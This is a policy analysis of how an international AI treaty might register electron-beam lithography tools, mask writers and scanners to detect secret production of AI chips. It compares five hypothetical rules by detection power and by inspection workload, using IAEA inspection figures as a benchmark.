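Inspectors would learn the most per visit if the treaty registered only multi-beam mask writers and the faster direct-write tools. This would take roughly 60 to 120 visits a year, while registering every electron-beam tool could take more than 2,000, and most of the extra visits would reveal nothing about AI chips. Light checks on shaped-beam writers would take little extra effort and close a real gap. No list of tools would catch a declared fab that secretly prints a forbidden design.

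### Five possible rules

No published proposal appears to set a rule for electron-beam tools, so these five are hypothetical:

- The full rule gives every electron-beam tool its own entry, including converted microscopes.
- The narrow rule gives entries only to multi-beam mask writers and to direct-write tools with many beams or columns.
- The tiered rule gives the same machines entries, has mask shops declare how many shaped-beam writers each site holds, and uses makers' sales reports for research systems.
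- The mask-set rule leaves out the tools and has mask shops report every set of masks and its customer.
- The scanner-only rule leaves out electron-beam tools and masks altogether.

Scanners stay in the registry under all five.

The nearest published scheme, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, also has tiers, but it sorts items by their role in chipmaking. It puts EUV scanners, inspection tools, ion implanters and machines that heat wafers in the first tier, masks and mask blanks in the second, and packaging equipment in the third. It does not list the machines that write masks.

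*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and two would control exports of fab equipment.

The table shows what each rule would reveal about four violations. The delays assume that inspectors visit the sites of individually listed tools twice a year, that other owners file a yearly form, and that inspectors visit mask shops every one to three months under the mask-set rule.

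| Rule | Undeclared fab with hidden scanners | Undeclared design in a declared fab | Direct-write fab | Laboratory tool turned to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner-only | A missing scanner, within about six months | Nothing, unless the fab also hides output | Nothing | Nothing |
| Narrow | Also a missing multi-beam writer, within about six months | Nothing more | A missing fast tool, within about six months | Nothing |
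| Tiered | Also a missing shaped-beam writer, within about a year | Nothing more | Same as narrow | An unusually large order, when the maker reports it |
| Full | Same as tiered | Nothing more | Same as narrow | A tool that has left its address, within about a year |
| Mask-set | An unexplained set of masks, within one to three months | An unexplained set of masks, within one to three months | Nothing | Nothing |
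| Other evidence needed | Satellite images, suppliers' sales, challenge inspections | Samples of unfinished chips, interviews | Purchases of other chipmaking machines | Project records, wafer purchases, interviews |

### An undeclared fab with hidden scanners

Scanner entries would account for most of what the registry catches, but the registry would have to list almost every scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put the theoretical limit for one DUV immersion scanner at 2.4 million wafer passes a year. They say a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 printing steps, and that an older scanner has to repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. That comes to 92 to 116 passes per wafer.

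The earlier estimate for a hidden programme was 14,500 wafers if only one die in ten worked. At 116 passes each, those wafers need about 1.7 million passes, which is within the limit for a single scanner. The programme might need several scanners, because real ones stop for maintenance and mask changes, and 7 nm chips would perform worse than an H100. But China alone has several hundred of these machines, so if 1 percent of them were missing from the registry, it could miss the whole programme.

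Service visits would help a treaty body keep track of immersion scanners, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it on site. Its engineers would notice fairly soon if a scanner had disappeared. Fedasiuk and Torres want allied governments to stop this servicing in China, to keep Chinese fabs from making advanced chips. A treaty body would want it to continue, because without it the body would lose a regular check on where the scanners are.

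A programme could also avoid the maker's records by buying parts through other countries and assembling a scanner at home. Fedasiuk and Torres consider this a real risk, though they think it is much harder than buying a complete machine. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has been testing a Chinese-made immersion scanner, and a foreign maker's delivery records would not include such machines.

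If inspectors missed a secret fab's scanners, an unexplained mask writer would give them a second chance to find the fab. The narrow rule covers only multi-beam writers, which a secret fab with EUV scanners would probably want. But a secret fab is more likely to have immersion scanners, because far more of them exist, and a shaped-beam writer could draw its masks within a few months. The tiered rule would cover that writer. The full rule would add university systems, which a secret fab would be very unlikely to choose for a full set of masks.

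The mask-set rule could give an earlier warning, since the programme needs its masks before it can print anything. While the programme was still testing its first wafers, inspectors might find a mask set that no declared fab had ordered. They would find nothing if the programme used stored masks or ordered them from a country outside the treaty.

Evidence of construction could come even earlier, because a fab takes years to build. Baker suggests looking for secret fabs with satellites and other national intelligence, checking suppliers' sales for unexplained purchases of materials and machines, and using challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular sites. Discovering that a mask writer is missing would be most useful alongside such evidence, because it could turn a vague suspicion about a building into a reason to inspect it.

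### A declared fab with an undeclared design

A government could cheat without a secret fab by printing a forbidden AI processor in a declared one and reporting the wafers as phone chips. Every scanner and mask writer would be at its declared address, and the fab's reported total output could be accurate too.

Only the mask-set rule would address this directly, because a new design needs new masks. However, the rule depends on mask shops disclosing what each chip is for.

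Inspectors could instead check the masks at the fab, where they already have to visit the scanners. Each mask carries an identifying code, and the fab must track which one it loads for each layer. Inspectors could compare those codes with a list of authorised designs without learning about any mask shop's other customers. A dishonest fab could put an authorised code on a forbidden mask, so inspectors would also need to check the chips it makes.

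Wasil and colleagues propose sampling chips partway through production to confirm that they contain the agreed control mechanisms. Inspectors could use the same samples to check the design. An advanced wafer often spends two months or more in a fab, so monthly visits would give inspectors at least one chance to sample each batch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes fab inspections to check that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips.

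If the fab also under-reported its output, Baker suggests putting counters on the machines, checking purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. For example, a process engineer would probably know that the "phone chip" was unusually large.

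Fab inspections would therefore provide most of the mask-set rule's protection against this violation, and inspectors would see the chips themselves. The main advantage of monitoring mask shops is that it could alert inspectors before the fab had made any chips.

### A fab that writes directly on wafers

A direct-write fab would need neither scanners nor masks, so the scanner-only rule and the mask-set rule would both miss it completely. Today's direct-write tools are too slow or too coarse for such a fab, so this violation is mainly a future risk.

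Under the narrow rule, makers would report each fast tool on delivery, and inspectors would visit the buyer twice a year, so inspectors could discover a missing machine, or a mask writer with a new wafer stage, within about six months. The tiered and full rules would do no better, and none of the three would reveal a tool that a government had secretly built for itself.

The programme would still need the rest of a chip factory. A direct-write fab needs the ion implanters, annealing machines and inspection tools in Al Ramiah and colleagues' first tier as much as an optical fab does. Tracking them would help inspectors notice either kind of fab, including one with home-made electron-beam tools. Factories that make ordinary chips also use these machines, so an unexplained purchase would be weaker evidence than a missing EUV scanner.

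### A laboratory tool turned to production

All five rules would probably miss a university or military laboratory that began drawing AI chips on its research system, because the tool would stay at its declared address. Under the full rule, inspectors might see half-finished processors during a visit, but only if the laboratory had left them in view.

Very little would escape the registration rules. A fine-beam system drawing 80 layers would expose two or three large dies a year, and most of those would fail. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. A government that wanted a few dozen secret chips could get them from that untraced stock much sooner than a laboratory could make them with an electron beam.

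Makers' sales reports would show an order for the thousands of systems that useful production would take, and random visits could find a large diversion. Baker gives the number of items that inspectors need to examine as

*n* = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M* / *N*)

where *F* is the number of rounds of inspection a year, *p* is the chance of finding at least one missing item, *M* is the number missing and *N* is the total. Suppose that the world has 3,000 research systems and inspectors want a 90 percent chance in one round. If 100 systems have disappeared, they need to check 68. If ten have disappeared, they need to check about 690. To find a single missing system they would have to check nearly all of them.

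### How many visits would each rule take?

Nuclear inspection gives a sense of how much inspection governments already accept. Baker cites 2,900 IAEA inspections in 2019 and the same number in 2020. The total has changed little since then. The IAEA reported more than 3,150 inspections at over 1,380 sites in 2024, and a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 for 2025. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic report on the agency's annual statement, gives more than 1,400 sites for 2025, an average of about two inspections per site.

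The site estimates for electron-beam tools start from the earlier tool counts. Multi-beam mask writers are probably at 25 to 50 sites, and fast direct-write tools are at no more than ten. If other mask shops have four shaped-beam writers each, there are 50 to 125 such shops. Another 15 to 150 factories may use single-beam tools for direct write. Between 300 and 1,000 institutions may have dedicated research systems, and another 300 to 1,000 may have only converted microscopes.

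Under the full rule, inspectors would visit each mask shop and fast direct-write tool twice a year and every other site once. Under the tiered rule, they would visit multi-beam sites and fast direct-write tools twice a year, and would visit once a year a fifth of the other mask shops and one in 50 of the laboratories and factories with dedicated single-beam systems. Under the mask-set rule, they would need to visit mask shops with multi-beam writers monthly and other mask shops quarterly, because one multi-beam writer can finish the EUV masks for a design in about ten days.

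The number of inspectors needed depends on how long each visit takes. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An IAEA bulletin puts the number who regularly do fieldwork at about 275, which works out to roughly 51 days each. The table is based on the assumption that two inspectors need two days, including travel, to check serial numbers, and four need three days to check a mask shop's jobs and scrapped plates.

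| Rule | Extra visits a year | Share of the IAEA's 2025 total | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 775–2,520 | 26–84% | 60–200 |
| Narrow | 60–120 | 2–4% | 5–10 |
| Tiered | 76–168 | 3–6% | 6–13 |
| Mask-set | 500–1,100 | 17–37% | 120–260 |
| Scanner-only | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The mask-set rule needs fewer visits than the full rule but possibly more inspectors, because reading a serial number is much quicker than tracing a year's plates. These ranges could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the narrow and tiered rules would need far less inspection work than the other two rules that add inspections.

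All five rules would also require visits to fabs. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern plants. Visiting 80 plants twice a year would take 160 inspections, and visiting them monthly to look for undeclared designs would take 960. If the treaty body had money for only a few hundred more inspections, it would probably do better to visit fabs more often than to visit physics departments.

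### Would a yearly form for every tool be better?

Defenders of the full rule could say that these figures overstate how much inspection it needs, because inspectors don't have to visit every registered site. The nuclear regime reserves some visits for particular questions. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 short-notice visits under the Additional Protocols among the 3,011 verifications that year. If inspectors visited only one in 50 of the laboratories and single-beam factories, the full rule would require about 170 to 410 visits a year.

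A complete list would also make any unlisted tool a violation in itself. Inspectors who found an unlisted electron-beam system would not have to prove that anyone was making chips with it. Under the narrow rule, the owner could say that research systems were exempt, and the inspectors might have no grounds to ask anything else.

This is the best argument for the full rule, but it depends on the list being accurate. A full registry would have about 900 to 6,900 entries. If honest owners made a mistake in one of every 20 entries, inspectors would have 45 to 345 discrepancies to resolve each year, nearly all of them harmless. The narrow rule would produce five to 11. Officials used to seeing so many late forms and serial number errors might well overlook a discrepancy that mattered.

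Penalties would also be awkward to apply. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that undeclared transfers or mismatched inventories could lead to export controls, sanctions or the loss of access to controlled parts. Those are plausible responses to a missing scanner, but no government would impose them over a student moving a pattern generator to another microscope. Violations that go unpunished soon stop being useful evidence.

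The treaty could keep most of the legal benefit without the list by banning the use of any electron-beam tool to make AI chips outside a declared fab and requiring owners to explain a tool when inspectors ask. Inspectors would then have a right to ask the owner about the system in the unmarked building, but would still have to show why they suspected chipmaking before imposing a penalty.

### What if a maker is outside the treaty?

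Sales reports cover only the makers that file them, so if a country with a toolmaker stayed out of the treaty, its tools could be sold anywhere without appearing in the registry. Members could require importers to declare these tools, but a government that was cheating would not submit the declarations.

The gap matters little for research systems, because registering their sales would reveal little anyway. It would be more serious for multi-beam mask writers, but their only two suppliers depend on companies in Austria and Japan. The worst case would be a new maker of fast direct-write tools. If the parts it needed came from member countries, members could respond by controlling those parts, as Fedasiuk and Torres recommend for scanners.

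Some countries might accept common reporting rules even if they refused the treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the Financial Action Task Force as a model for supervising AI computing without a formal treaty. The task force's members agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Toolmaking countries could review one another's sales records in the same way. That would make it harder for a country to overlook its own exports, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect a buyer.

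Sales reports also depend on how the maker describes each tool. Fedasiuk and Torres criticise export controls that rely on the buyer's declared purpose, because Chinese firms bought scanners for older chips and then used them to make 7 nm chips. They would classify scanners by measurable features such as wavelength and overlay. A registry should do the same for electron-beam tools. If the label on the order decided the tier, a buyer could avoid an individual entry by calling a fast direct-write tool a research system.

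### Is it worth registering electron-beam tools at all?

The strongest case for the scanner-only rule is that a cheating government has easier options than building a secret fab. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, hidden data centres will become too small to find, and that this will happen before secret fabs become practical. If so, the money for inspecting mask writers might be better spent searching for existing chips.

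According to the same paper, however, if inspectors track all new chips successfully, they only need to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins. Chips that escaped the search would become less useful as they aged or failed, and a government would have to replace them to keep a secret programme going. Control over production therefore becomes more important the longer the treaty lasts. The narrow and tiered rules would require 60 to 170 visits a year, which would divert little inspection effort from the initial search.

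### Could better tools overtake the rule?

A narrow rule written for today's machines could miss later ones. *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) judged that multi-beam systems weren't ready to replace optical lithography in high-volume production, partly because there was no settled way to supply their beams with enough data. MAPPER's results of one wafer an hour came four years later.

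The treaty would need a review clause with a measure that doesn't depend on the number of beams. One possibility is the number of working chips a tool could make in a year:

*C* = 8,760 × *w* / (*L* × *h*)

where *w* is the number of working chips per wafer, *L* is the number of layers and *h* is the hours the tool needs to write one layer. With 29 working chips per wafer and 80 layers, this is about 3,200 / *h*. A tool that takes ten hours per layer could make about 320 chips a year, and one that takes an hour could make 3,200.

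Drafters could then work back from the treaty's limit on chips to a writing speed. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s, which one tool could make in a year if it wrote a layer in about 200 hours. Under that treaty, any faster tool should have its own entry if it can draw features fine enough for an AI chip. A research system with a fine beam takes about 2,950 hours per layer, so it would not need its own entry. If a treaty covered only clusters of 100,000 chips, even 100 tools working together would each have to write a layer in about three hours to make enough chips for one cluster in a year.

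These figures assume a good fab's yield, so they overstate what most tools could produce. That bias is reasonable for a threshold because a tool would enter the registry before it became dangerous. They also assume that the tool can hold 300 mm wafers, so makers should have to tell the treaty body when they begin fitting wafer stages to multi-beam columns, without waiting for the next review.

The procedure for changing the rule matters as much as the threshold. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. The review clause should let the treaty body add tools by vote. It should also require regular reviews, perhaps every two years, because the IAEA went 25 years without using its power to amend its equipment list.

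Governments might worry that others would use the clause to weaken the registry, just as negotiators of the early nuclear safeguards worried about flexible rules. The treaty could guard against this by making tools harder to remove than to add. But in Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council governing the agreement begins with only the United States and China as members, and either could presumably block an addition that affected its own toolmakers.

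Their proposal would also restrict research that could endanger the treaty's verification methods. The restriction mainly targets machine learning, but governments could extend it to work on fast direct-write tools with resolution fine enough for AI chips. That would slow the technology down, while a registry would only record its arrival. Companies that want such tools for lasers and sensors would also be affected, and would probably resist the restriction much more strongly than registration.
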